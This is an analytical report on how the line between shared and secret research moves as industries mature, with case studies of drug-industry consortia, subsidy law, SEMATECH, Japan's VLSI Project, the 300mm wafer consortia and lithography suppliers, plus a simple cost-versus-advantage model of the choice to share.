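# How the boundary of precompetitive research shifts as industries mature

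## What precompetitive research is and why the line might move

Precompetitive research is research that rival firms are willing to share because none of them expects to win customers by owning the results. What counts as precompetitive can change within living memory, even at one company. For *The Rise Of Precompetitive Collaboration*, a trade-press article from about the end of 2012, Dutton interviewed Barry Springer, a senior director at Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson. Springer said that Janssen used to work with other companies on technology for screening (testing large numbers of molecules for a useful effect) and on methods for measuring how molecules bind to drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. It kept secret its work on finding targets and confirming that they mattered. By the time of the interview, firms were more willing to share data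 about target molecules too, at least within a specific class, and to compete much later in drug development, where Springer thought they could add more value.

In this report, "the line" is the boundary between the research that rivals share and the research that each keeps to itself. It moves outward when firms share more, inward when they share less, and sideways when they stop sharing one kind of work and start sharing another. One explanation is that the line moves as the industry matures. A mature industry here means one with high development costs, specialised suppliers, and firms that compete in settled ways. These conditions may not all appear together, so anyone testing the explanation has to look for each one separately. Knowing whether the explanation is right has some practical use now, because the companies that train the most capable AI models have to decide which of their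 safety research to do jointly, and older industries have decades of experience with the same choice.

Springer's account is a good starting point but fairly weak evidence. He was one manager at one company, he led Janssen's part in a joint research venture called Enlight Biosciences, and he gave no figures for how much his company shared before or after. About a decade later, Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, similarly observed that the industry's idea of what counts as precompetitive has been expanding, although companies and academic researchers still draw the boundary in different places. This is also informed opinion, not measurement. Together, the accounts make it likely that attitudes in the drug industry changed, but they don't show how far practice followed, or why.

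### Partners and the law

Firms usually share research through a consortium, in which several firms, often with public bodies, fund and run joint work. Joining can cost little. Dutton gives the example of the Massachusetts Neuroscience Consortium, where $250,000 from each of seven companies was enough because academic laboratories did much of the work. TransCelerate BioPharma began in August 2012 with ten drug companies as members and set out to fix shared problems in running clinical trials, such as the training of trial sites and the format of trial data. Its interim chief executive, Garry Neil, estimated that such ventures need millions of dollars.

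Horizontal collaboration is joint work between firms that sell competing products, such as two chipmakers studying a manufacturing problem together. When a firm works with its suppliers or customers, as a chipmaker does with the company that builds its machines, the collaboration is vertical. A firm can usually tell a supplier more than it would tell a competitor, because the supplier does not sell a rival product. But the supplier may later sell what it has learned to every chipmaker in the market, which makes the results of a private arrangement available to the firm's competitors.

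Competition authorities worry mainly about horizontal collaboration, because people who meet to plan research can also discuss prices or agree to delay improvements. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, above all price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. In outline, the challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The firms may answer with a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have developed alone, and the challenger may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. Congress applied this test to joint research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Calling a project precompetitive does not exempt it from the test, because a court would look at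 what the firms did.

The legal risk also affects how firms share. Chad Landmon, a lawyer Dutton interviewed, advised companies to separate the people on a joint project from the rest of the firm where possible, so that those working on a shared Alzheimer's project would not also work on the company's own Alzheimer's drugs. The advice is sensible, but a company with only a handful of Alzheimer's specialists must either lend them to the consortium and do without them on its own projects, or keep them and send people who know less. Enlight took a different approach. Its members dealt with Enlight and not directly with each other, which gave their trade secrets some protection.

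### The word in law

"Precompetitive" is usually used loosely, but for some years it had an exact legal meaning in subsidy law, where governments needed to agree on how much they could help industrial research without distorting trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defined the term in its 1994 *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*. The agreement listed certain subsidies as "non-actionable", meaning that other countries could not normally challenge them or respond with extra import duties. Research grants could qualify if the government paid no more than 75 per cent of the cost of industrial research, or 50 per cent of the cost of "pre-competitive development activity".

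A footnote to the treaty defined precompetitive development as the translation of findings from industrial research into a plan, blueprint or design for a new or improved product, process or service. It could include "a first prototype which would not be capable of commercial use". Pilot projects also qualified if they could not be converted to industrial or commercial use. Routine alterations to existing products did not qualify, even if they were improvements. Industrial research, the stage before, meant a planned search for new knowledge that might be useful in developing products. The treaty allowed governments to pay a smaller share of precompetitive development than of industrial research because development was closer to the market.

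Article 31 of the treaty limited the provision to five years, after which the WTO's subsidies committee could extend it. The WTO agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, and a US Department of Commerce report of June 1999 stated that the provision would expire at the end of that year unless the committee agreed by consensus to keep it. The committee did not, and the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) now describes the provisions on these "green light" subsidies as expired, which leaves only subsidies open to industry in general protected from challenge. The footnote remains in the treaty, but no rule in force depends on it. The lapse was hardly a rejection of the definition, and the 1999 report had found no evidence that the protected category weakened the rest of the agreement.

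European law kept the term for longer. The European Union restricts state aid, the help that its member governments give to particular companies, and in the 1990s the European Commission revised its rules on aid for research. The revision was meant to take account of the new subsidies treaty, according to *Community framework for state aid for research and development*, a notice on CORDIS, the Commission's research portal. The European Commission (2004) copied the definitions of research stages from an annex to those rules into its regulation on aid to small and medium-sized firms, four years after the treaty's provision had lapsed. As amended, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 70/2001* (2001) defined "pre-competitive development" almost as the treaty had, and likewise included "an initial prototype which could not be used commercially". Governments could pay the full cost of fundamental research,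 60 per cent of industrial research and 35 per cent of precompetitive development. Bonuses could raise the two lower figures to at most 75 and 50 per cent, the treaty's own limits.

Two years later, the Commission's general rules on research aid no longer used the term. The European Commission's *Community Framework for State Aid for Research and Development and Innovation* (2006) calls the stage after industrial research "experimental development". The new category was wider and included some prototypes that a company could use commercially, where the prototype was necessarily the final product and was too expensive to build just for demonstration (a satellite would be an example). If the company later earned money from the prototype, it had to deduct that revenue from the costs on which it claimed aid. The Commission acknowledged that the category now included certain innovation activities,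 and that innovation might not run in a straight line from laboratory to market. It kept the stages because the size of a permitted grant still depended on how close the work was to a sale. Guidelines of the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which polices state aid in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, refer to a newer Commission framework of 2014.

These definitions sort research by its distance from the market, not by whether rivals share it, so a company working alone could do "pre-competitive development" and collect a grant for it. In the drug industry, distance from the market can be a poor predictor of sharing. Janssen kept its search for targets secret, though that work comes near the start of drug development, years before anything resembling a prototype. Ten companies set up TransCelerate to work together on clinical trials, which come near the end. Neil told Dutton that TransCelerate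 concentrated on standards and processes and avoided projects that might involve conflicts of interest or disputes over intellectual property. The members apparently looked for work in which they had little to fight over, whatever its stage. "Precompetitive" here therefore means what rivals are willing to share, except where a law uses the term in its legal sense.

### Three versions of the claim

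The idea that the line moves as an industry matures can mean at least three things, and the same evidence may support one and count against another.

In the simplest account, the line moves outward as an industry matures. Firms begin by guarding nearly everything, discover that they are all paying to solve the same problems, and share more with each decade. Springer's story fits this account well. It would count against the account if a mature industry took work back from its consortia and kept it in-house, with no sign that the industry had become less mature.

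In another version, firms in a mature industry share different work from firms in a young one, but not necessarily more. A consortium might give up its research on manufacturing tools once specialised suppliers sell them, and turn to safety standards or common data formats. A history supports this version only if firms stopped sharing one kind of work at about the time they started sharing another. In Springer's account, the new sharing was added to the old. Janssen was still developing research technology jointly, through Enlight, while firms were opening up their target data.

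In the remaining version, maturity itself doesn't push the line in either direction. The line moves outward when research becomes more expensive and inward when owning the result becomes more valuable, and either can happen in an industry of any age. Springer's account also fits this version. Dutton describes a period of tight funding, and Springer complained that capital was flowing to molecules with a quicker return, leaving research technology short of money. If the companies were generous because they lacked money, a richer decade might make them secretive again, however mature they had become. This version would be wrong if the line kept moving while cost and rivalry stayed the same, or if it did not move after large changes in either.

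### A small model of the choice to share

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate why cost and rivalry might have opposite effects. It is original to this report.

Suppose that a project costs C and that n firms could split the bill equally. Let A be the exclusive advantage, the profit that a firm gains from having a result its rivals lack. A firm that does the project alone pays C and keeps A. A firm that shares pays C/n and gives up A. Whatever else the result is worth to the firm, it gets in both cases, so that part drops out of the comparison. Sharing saves the firm C minus C/n, and the firm shares if the saving is greater than the advantage it gives up:

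C(1 − 1/n) > A

Suppose four firms can split the cost of a project equally, or each can do the work alone for an exclusive advantage worth $20 million. If the project costs $10 million, sharing saves each firm only $7.5 million, so each keeps the work to itself. If it costs $40 million, sharing saves each firm $30 million, so they share. The switch comes at a cost of about $26.7 million. The two projects differ only in cost. Their results are equally valuable and equally far from the customer, so a definition based on stages of research would put both on the same side of the line.

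After the first few partners, adding another saves each firm little more. Two firms save half the cost each, four save three quarters and ten save nine tenths. Each new partner is also another rival who will have the result. The model holds A fixed, but in practice A probably rises with the size of the group, since a firm that shares a secret with one of its nine competitors still has some advantage over the other eight.

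Under the model, rising costs should push the line outward. Chipmaking seems a good test, and the cost of moving factories to 300-millimetre silicon wafers is an obvious case. William Spencer, a former chairman of SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' research consortium, described the pressure at a workshop reported in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011). By 1985, he said, a new chip factory cost about a billion dollars. A company faced a huge loss if it built the wrong one and lost its market share if it built none, yet firms were working separately on the same manufacturing problems.

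However, the prediction holds only if A rises more slowly than C. If the project that costs 40 also brings an exclusive advantage of 35, that advantage exceeds the saving of 30, and the firms go back to working alone. In an industry where the first firm to reach each generation of product takes most of the profit, costs could rise with every generation without firms sharing any more research.

The other prediction is that firms with more to lose, often the leaders, will hold back. Suppose A is 35 for the leading firm and 10 for each of the other three. If a project costs 40, a four-way split would save the leader only 30, so it declines. The other three still go ahead, because splitting the cost among themselves saves each about 26.7. If the project costs 14, a four-way split would save each firm 10.5, just enough for the three smaller ones. But the leader declines again, and a three-way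 split would save each of the others only 9.3, so the project falls apart. A leader's refusal may therefore do little harm to expensive joint projects but end cheap ones that all the other firms wanted. A leader whose strength lies in its factories or sales force might still join, since it may lose very little by sharing a laboratory method.

As an industry matures, both A and C in the inequality can change. High development costs raise C. Settled competition may lower A for early research, if firms have learned that they win customers at some later step, which is roughly what Springer described. Specialised suppliers also lower A, because a firm gains little exclusive advantage from developing a tool that a rival can buy, but they leave the consortium with less to do. This favours the version of the claim in which the line can move either way. The support is only theoretical, since the model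 assumes from the start that firms weigh cost against advantage.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality compares sharing a project with doing it alone, which is the wrong comparison for much joint research. The seven members of the Massachusetts consortium together contributed $1.75 million. The model would credit each with saving $1.5 million, but that is correct only if each would otherwise have spent the full $1.75 million alone. Where no firm would have done the work alone, there is no such saving, and the test is whether the result is worth more to a member than its contribution. Many such projects will pass this test easily. Their existence shows that firms found something worth doing together, but it is weak evidence of how much they had been keeping from each other.

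Firms can also benefit from a project without joining it. In the example, each member pays 10 for its part of a project costing 40, while an outsider who reads the published results pays nothing. If all four firms wait for the others, nobody does the project, although every one of them would have gained from it. The European Commission gave this free riding as a reason for subsidising research. It argued that companies tend to rely on the general knowledge that others create, which makes them unwilling to create it themselves, and that in some cases no market for the work exists. It also listed the difficulty of finding suitable partners and coordinating with them. A consortium can limit free riding by giving its results to members only, which works for a database but much less well for a standard, because a standard is of little use until outsiders adopt it too.

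Barrett thinks outsiders who wait for someone else's solution do worse than they imagine, even though waiting looks free of risk. He argues that members also gain from the conversations and working relationships, even when a project disappoints. This seems right where the useful knowledge is hard to write down. But he doesn't estimate how large this benefit is, and a finance department will want an estimate when it compares a membership fee with a free download.

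Members also disagree about what to work on, which the model leaves out because it covers only the decision whether to share a single project. TransCelerate began with 30 candidate projects and chose five. Baruch Harris, the chief business officer of Enlight, told Dutton that joint ventures should take on risky projects with large payoffs. Springer, whose company was a member of Enlight, also saw opportunities in well-tested technology, and described a shared database of toxicology results from before human trials as high in value and low in risk. Both positions are reasonable, and a consortium with a limited budget may have to choose between them.

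Joining a consortium also doesn't settle how much a firm will share. In the Institute of Medicine summary, Spencer recalled that in the early days of SEMATECH an engineer told him her company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Her employer had paid to join but meant to share nothing, which a list of members would not have shown. Spencer thought cooperation soon proved its worth because members could jointly solve problems that each had been trying to solve alone, but he was a former head of SEMATECH.

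The model's most awkward limit is that A is hard to estimate, because firms have to decide whether to share a result before they know what it will be worth. When asked about the payback from joint projects, Springer told Dutton that "the development timeline is long, and you would have to back-calculate". Janssen relied on its strategic priorities, the opportunity, and the chances of technical and regulatory success. If companies cannot quantify A in advance, an outsider studying them decades later is unlikely to do better. Inferring A from what the firms did, by supposing that a company which refused to share must have had a lot to lose, would make the model impossible to disprove. Testing it requires separate evidence of what a firm stood to lose, such as its market position before the decision, or whether it was already selling or licensing the kind of result that the consortium wanted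 to share.

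## Chipmakers learn what they will share, 1976 to 1998

In March 1976 five Japanese companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, began joint research on very large scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting far more transistors on a single chip. The Japanese government was opening its computer market to foreign firms and feared that its own computer makers would not survive. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the state-owned telephone company provided much of the impetus for the project. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, even say that Japanese firms were coerced into collaborating in the 1970s. If they are right, pressure from MITI may have led the companies to share more in the VLSI Project than they would have chosen to.

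Accounts of the budget differ. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts the project's research spending at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or roughly 40 per cent. The National Bureau of Standards, then the American government's measurement laboratory, gave much the same figures in 1978 and converted the total to over $300 million. But Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, gives a budget of 130 billion yen and a public share of 22 per cent. The government's contribution is about 29 billion yen in both versions. Sakakibara's total is larger because it covers 1975 to 1985, and the companies kept paying for joint work after the subsidies ended in 1980.

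All five companies and the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory sent researchers to a common laboratory. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the common laboratory did the more basic work and was expected to use about a fifth of the project's resources. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric jointly owned another laboratory, and NEC and Toshiba owned a third. So although other governments later copied the project as a model of cooperation between rivals, it seems to have spent most of its money outside the common laboratory.

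METI says that the project designated its research themes as fields in which the members did not compete. Yasuo Tarui, who came from the government laboratory to direct the common laboratory, explained its success in a similar way. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* reports that he credited the choice of themes that were fundamental and common to the members. Tarui was judging his own laboratory, but the division of the budget supports his main point. The members had agreed in advance what to put in the common laboratory, and they put rather little there.

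By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Many people in both countries credited the VLSI Project, although Ham and colleagues note that its direct effect on the companies' performance is far from clear. Success made the companies less willing to share. Their own research budgets had grown, and they refused to contribute to new MITI consortia. The ministry's two large computing projects of the 1980s, the Supercomputer and Fifth Generation projects, aimed at long-term research and met with company resistance and small budgets. A National Academies account of later Japanese consortia describes virtually no collaboration in the 1980s. That is probably an exaggeration, since the VLSI companies funded some joint work until about 1986. But Japanese chipmakers do seem to have narrowed the range of research they would share as their industry grew larger and more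 experienced.

### Basic research and close rivals

Companies in other Japanese industries continued to form consortia, enough of them to compare. Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to identify every government-sponsored consortium of companies formed in Japan between 1980 and 1992 for *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), and had usable data on about 145. For each one, they counted the members' patents in the consortium's technologies before, during and after the project. The VLSI Project is too early to be in the sample.

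Consortia that did more basic research had better results. The measure of basic research is subjective, since it came from a survey in which research managers rated the projects on a five-point scale, but the result held in every version of the analysis that included it. Consortia whose members competed closely, measured by how often two members sold in the same market among 591 narrowly defined product markets, generally did worse. This result is weaker, because it lost statistical significance when the analysis allowed for unmeasured differences between firms and between consortia, and it disappeared in the smaller sample with survey answers.

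These results fit the idea that rivals cooperate best on work that is some distance from what they sell. However, patents measure what a consortium produced, and a project can fail for many reasons other than its members' reluctance to share. The timing of the patents is more direct evidence of where firms drew the line between shared and private research. In many of these projects, the consortium owned the patents on joint research, not the firm whose researchers made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that members' lead in patenting over similar firms outside levelled off or shrank four to eight years after a consortium began, when most consortia were ending, and then grew substantially. They suspect that firms held back useful discoveries until they could own them, but concede that firms may have done more research of their own once the joint work was over. In interviews,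 though, companies said they would often run a parallel programme in-house when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising, which suggests that firms were still deciding what to keep to themselves during officially shared projects.

### An American law for joint research

American chipmakers could not easily have copied the VLSI Project in the 1970s, because antitrust law made it risky for competitors to do research together. Congress reduced the risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. According to *SEMATECH*, by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the VLSI Project's apparent success influenced the Act.

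The Act covered joint research and development, from theoretical analysis and experiments to building and testing prototypes, as well as the exchange of research information. It did not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably required them, or agreements to restrict what the members made and sold. Congress therefore set the boundary of protected research close to the prototype, roughly where the subsidies treaty would set its own ten years later.

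For ventures inside that boundary, the Act required courts to apply the rule of reason. A private plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case can normally collect three times its actual loss. But under the Act, if the members of a research venture notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff could recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct the notice described. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call this a partial antitrust exemption. The phrase is a little generous, since a court could still find a notified venture unlawful and the government could still sue to stop it.

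The 1984 Act did not cover joint factories. In 1989 four chipmakers and three computer companies tried to set up one, U.S. Memories, to make memory chips. They sought $500 million from shareholders and $500 million in loans, but gave up in January 1990 after failing to find enough backers. Mayer (1990), in *SEMATECH 1990*, a report to Congress, attributes the failure to falling memory prices and to growing production in Korea and Europe, which left potential members with less reason to fear dependence on Japan. Legal protection would probably not have saved the plan. Congress nevertheless extended the Act to joint production in 1993, but reduced damages only for ventures whose main production facilities were in the United States and whose controlling members came from countries that treated American firms fairly in such ventures. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that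 develop technical standards, though not to the companies taking part in them.

By the end of 1995, companies had registered over 575 consortia under the Act, in industries including cars, aerospace and telecommunications. Many firms evidently found registration worthwhile, but the count doesn't measure how much new sharing the Act caused. Nobody had kept a register of joint research before 1984, and a venture that would have gone ahead anyway had good reason to file a notice, because filing reduced the damages it might have to pay.

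At a symposium reported in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that fear of antitrust action had kept chipmakers from telling each other much about their work except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, he said, they discovered that they were all working on essentially the same problems, and they were able to cut duplicated research and blind alleys. Clark McFadden, the lawyer who chaired the panel, thought it unlikely that chipmakers would have formed SEMATECH without government participation, even if antitrust had been no obstacle.

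### SEMATECH changes its agenda

SEMATECH began in 1987, when American chipmakers were losing money and market share to Japanese ones. Moore recalled that American factories got 80 to 90 per cent of their wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) through the production line successfully, while Japanese factories managed 98 per cent. With the same machines, a Japanese plant produced two or three times as many wafers in the same time. Moore thought American firms were excellent at developing new chips but weak in manufacturing.

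Thirteen companies founded SEMATECH, and a fourteenth had joined by 1988. A member paid one per cent of its chip sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department matched the members' contributions, which gave the consortium a budget of about $200 million a year. Only American companies could join. NEC, which had a factory in the United States, applied in 1988, and SEMATECH turned it away.

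SEMATECH's original plan was for its members to improve their manufacturing together. It would build production lines in Austin, Texas, and develop complete processes on them. A process is the recipe for a chip, a sequence of more than a hundred steps with the settings for each. IBM and AT&T agreed to supply the processes for the first line, which would make circuits with features of 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Later lines would go down to 0.5 and 0.35 microns. Members would then use the finished processes in their own factories. SEMATECH would work much like a manufacturing company, except that it would not sell chips.

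The plan ran into trouble almost at once, because a chipmaker's profits depend heavily on its process. Two companies may buy the same machines, but the one with the better process gets more working chips from each wafer. Ham and colleagues say that members were reluctant to share the process technologies critical to their success in the market, and they give this as the main reason SEMATECH changed its agenda in its second year. The consortium moved from joint projects on members' own processes toward projects with their American suppliers of equipment and materials.

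Mayer, writing in 1990, gives a more complicated explanation. SEMATECH couldn't afford both full production lines and a programme to help suppliers. Robert Noyce, its chief executive, thought it would have had to sell chips to pay for a complete line. A complete line would also have needed a chip to make, so members would have had to hand over advanced designs and processes, and Mayer was unsure whether they would have agreed. Meanwhile, American suppliers' share of the world market for chipmaking equipment fell from 66 per cent in 1984 to 49.5 per cent in 1988, partly because the yen rose. American chipmakers complained that several Japanese suppliers were making them wait two years or more for the most advanced machines.

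The two explanations are compatible. The members' secrecy explains what SEMATECH dropped, and the suppliers' decline explains what it took up instead. I put somewhat more weight on secrecy than Mayer does.

Mayer's report recommended continued federal funding, which was easier to justify to Congress for a consortium that had adapted to help struggling suppliers than for one whose members would not confide in each other.

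The change also exposed a split among the members. The largest already had advanced processes and mainly wanted to keep good American suppliers in business. The smaller ones had hoped SEMATECH would give them leading-edge processes, which the new agenda put second. This is close to what the sharing inequality predicts, since the firms with the best processes had the most to lose by sharing them. Three members, including Micron, had left by 1993.

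SEMATECH shifted its spending to match the new agenda. Outside research made up 20 per cent of its planned budget in 1988, 30 per cent in 1989, 53 per cent ($137 million) in 1990 and over 60 per cent by 1991. SEMATECH reorganised in June 1989 to handle the extra contracts, and kept the Austin factory mainly for testing machines. For its later production lines, engineers from SEMATECH and the member companies designed a generic process. It was good enough to test machines under realistic strain, but deliberately different from the processes that members used for the chips they sold.

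Suppliers also had secrets to protect, and a toolmaker that brought a prototype to a common facility risked letting a rival learn how it worked. Arguments over intellectual property held up the first contracts, and SEMATECH had signed only three by the end of June 1989. The head of the suppliers' association blamed these arguments for most of the delay, while SEMATECH's chief operating officer put some of it down to structure and staffing. SEMATECH then began to negotiate rights case by case, and signed fourteen more contracts in the second half of the year. Most equipment projects eventually moved to the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property.

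The chipmakers still shared money, test results and a common view of what they needed from a machine. In one early project, SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 machines for printing circuit patterns from an American supplier, GCA, and lend them to at least five members. The members would run the machines on their own production lines, compare them with foreign ones and share the improvements. SEMATECH also developed a standard way to calculate a machine's lifetime cost, including service and maintenance. Intel estimated that this method had cut the operating costs of one etching machine by more than half. A chipmaker could contribute to either project without revealing its manufacturing recipe.

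Sharing through suppliers had a drawback for the members, because any chipmaker that bought a better machine benefited from it. John Horrigan's doctoral research, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH also gained stock-market value when the consortium announced technical results. The strongest gains went to members that made both chips and the computers or other systems that used them, while members that made only chips gained little.

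It is less clear whether SEMATECH saved its members money. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members spent slightly less on research relative to their sales, and concluded that the consortium had mostly replaced work that each firm would otherwise have done alone. Sakakibara found a similar pattern in Japan, where firms were more likely to cut their research spending when they joined a consortium of companies with similar technology. If this is right, the saving in the inequality was real, at least for part of the work. Flamm and Wang object that the fall in spending is not enough to show this. In the standard economic models, firms that jointly commit to research may also spend less when little of it would have leaked to rivals anyway. The effect Irwin and Klenow found was also small and only marginally significant.

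### Two consortia for a larger wafer

In the mid-1990s chipmakers began preparing for wafers 300 millimetres across instead of 200. A larger wafer holds about two and a half times as many chips of the same size, which makes each chip cheaper. But it is heavier and more fragile, so factories needed more automation, new software and new carriers to move the wafers between machines. Suppliers had to redesign nearly all their tools. Ham and colleagues expected developing 300-millimetre tools to cost more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the 200-millimetre tools of the early 1980s.

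Factories had also become more expensive. An industry executive quoted by Ham and colleagues said that a factory cost about $100 million in the mid-1980s and lasted nearly ten years, whereas by 1997 it cost $1 billion and lasted five. On those figures, the cost per year of use had risen twentyfold. William Spencer recalled that a factory already cost about $1 billion by 1985, which looks roughly a decade too early. Mayer estimated that a plant making the newest memory chips cost more than $400 million in 1990, which falls between the executive's two figures.

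In earlier changes of wafer size, one company had gone first. Intel led the move to 150 millimetres and IBM the move to 200. The leader bought or made the test wafers, subsidised the suppliers' development work and guaranteed to buy the finished tools, in return for using the new machines before anyone else. But Intel needed two years longer than it had expected to reach full production in its first 150-millimetre factory, and IBM had similar trouble making its new tools reliable. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that the benefits of leading alone had not covered the cost, and a former IBM engineer called IBM's experience a "fiasco". These recollections come from companies that had since joined a consortium, but the production delays are documented and would have reduced any profit from being early.

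This time no company volunteered. Thirteen chipmakers set up the International 300mm Initiative in late 1995 as a subsidiary of SEMATECH: six American, three European, three Korean and one Taiwanese. Ten Japanese companies considered joining, then founded their own consortium, Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies (Selete), in early 1996. All but two of the world's 25 largest chipmakers belonged to one or the other. Neither consortium took government money.

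The members agreed on standards before the suppliers had built most of the tools, which the industry had never done for a major change of wafer size. Chipmakers had used ten different carrier systems for 200-millimetre wafers, so they had to either pay for custom connections between machines or buy only from suppliers whose machines were compatible. For 300-millimetre wafers, the two consortia accepted only two carrier systems and required suppliers to support both. Chipmakers give up almost no competitive advantage by sharing a carrier system, because no customer chooses a chip based on how its wafer was carried between machines.

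The consortia shared different amounts beyond that. The International 300mm Initiative started with $26 million for 18 months, about $2 million from each member, after early plans for as much as $100 million a year drew too little support. It tested tools, mostly with engineers on loan from its members, and left suppliers to improve the tools and own the results. Selete's members committed about $280 million over five years. They ran a central laboratory, helped develop the tools and expected to own patents jointly with the suppliers. Even Selete had to put up temporary barriers in its laboratory between competing machines, and it later moved some of the testing to suppliers' sites, much as SEMATECH had done.

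Chipmakers set the date for changing wafer size, but suppliers paid most of the bill and took most of the financial risk. Suppliers had spent an estimated $4 billion by the middle of 1998, and by then chipmakers no longer needed the tools so soon. Chipmakers had learned to print smaller circuits faster than expected, so they could fit more chips on the old wafers, and a slump that began in 1997 had left existing factories with spare capacity. High-volume production slipped from 2000 to 2002. Suppliers that had kept to the consortia's timetable, at $25 million or more for each tool, were worse off than those that had ignored it. Moore thought the industry had to change wafer size in "lock step", because suppliers could not afford to develop new generations of equipment for both sizes. But such coordination can also lead the whole industry to make the same mistake.

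### Sideways, then outward

SEMATECH's members gave up most of the joint work on processes that their founding plan called for and did more joint work on tools. The boundary of shared research had still moved outward since 1986, when American chipmakers shared very little, because both kinds of joint work were new. The comparison with the founding plan is more informative because it shows which work the firms tried to share and then took back. It only partly supports the second version of the claim. Firms did exchange one kind of sharing for another, but they turned to the suppliers because those suppliers were failing, not because the industry had matured and suppliers had taken over the consortium's old job.

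Chipmakers shared more of their development work in the move to 300-millimetre wafers, most likely because of the cost. If thirteen firms had split a development bill of $10 billion equally, each would have saved about $9.2 billion, so a firm would have preferred to lead alone only if it expected an exclusive advantage worth more than that. For comparison, Intel, the largest chipmaker in the world, had chip sales of $13.6 billion in 1995. The previous generation's bill was $1 billion, so the advantage would have had to exceed only about $920 million, which a confident leader might have hoped to achieve.

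This calculation makes the model look better than it should, because the chipmakers never split the $10 billion. The two consortia's initial budgets came to about $306 million, or three per cent of it, and suppliers paid much of the rest. The members mainly shared the work of setting standards and testing tools, and they saved money because none of them had to subsidise a whole industry's development alone any more. Exclusive advantage had also fallen, or at least the leaders thought so, after two disappointing attempts to profit from going first. Because costs rose while the expected advantage fell, the episode cannot show how much effect either change would have had on its own.

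Maturity explains less, because only one of its three parts, development cost, clearly rose between 1976 and 1998. Specialised suppliers were not new, since independent equipment makers had appeared in the United States in the 1970s, before SEMATECH existed. Competition had not settled either, as Japanese firms took the lead in memory chips from American firms in the 1980s and then lost ground to Korean and Taiwanese firms in the 1990s. The Japanese companies' retreat from joint research in the 1980s also counts against the simple version, in which the boundary of precompetitive research moves steadily outward, though not decisively, because a ministry had pushed them into sharing.

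Ham and colleagues offer another explanation, that chipmakers cooperate when they face a collective crisis. The VLSI Project, SEMATECH and Selete all fit. This is consistent with the inequality if the most dangerous rivals are outside the group. When five Japanese firms shared a result in 1978, each lost an advantage over the other four, but all five gained on IBM. SEMATECH protected the same kind of advantage when it refused NEC. The International 300mm Initiative is harder to explain this way. American chipmakers were doing well when they founded it, and they let in European, Korean and Taiwanese competitors. Selete also accepted Samsung as a client in 1997. Nearly every large chipmaker was in one consortium or the other, so there were few outsiders left to gain on. The cost of the new tools better explains why so many rivals took part.

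## Lithography passes from consortia to one supplier, 1985 to 2026

Lithography, the step that prints the circuits, is the largest single expense in equipping a chip factory. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a silicon wafer. The wafer has a light-sensitive coating called a resist. Chemicals wash away the parts of the resist that the light has reached, leaving the pattern. The usual machine, a stepper, exposes one small area, moves the wafer along and exposes the next. A chip of the mid-1990s needed 20 to 25 masks. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, so a chipmaker with a better machine can make faster chips and fit more of them on each wafer.

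Chipmakers built simpler exposure machines for themselves in the 1970s, but by the mid-1990s the leading American chipmakers had all stopped, even though having their own machines seemed to offer an advantage over rivals. Pieczulewski (1995), in *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, interviewed lithography managers at six of them and concluded that the work had become too unlike the rest of their business. The glass for a lens took three months to cool, the optics in a Nikon stepper weighed nearly 2,000 pounds, and the skills needed to make them were of no use in a chipmaker's other products.

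Developing a new machine cost $50 million to $100 million in the early 1990s, and Pieczulewski cites an estimate that a toolmaker needed at least a fifth of the world market to stay in business. Hitachi was the last major chipmaker to develop steppers. It built them mostly for its own factories, struggled to sell them to anyone else, and announced in 1993 that it was withdrawing from the business. A specialised supplier can spread the development cost over every chipmaker that buys the machine, which achieves much of what a consortium would without requiring rivals to meet.

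### American toolmakers lose the market

According to Pieczulewski, American companies' share of the world market for lithography equipment fell from nearly 90 per cent in the late 1970s to less than 20 per cent by the late 1980s. Other figures show a less steep fall. Market data that he reproduces put the American share at 62 per cent in 1982 and 21 per cent in 1989, while *Federal Research* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts it at 71 per cent in 1983 and 29 per cent in 1988. The two series probably count slightly different machines. American sales fell only slightly, from $240 million in 1982 to $215 million in 1989, but the market nearly tripled in those years, and Japanese companies, chiefly Nikon and Canon, took most of the growth.

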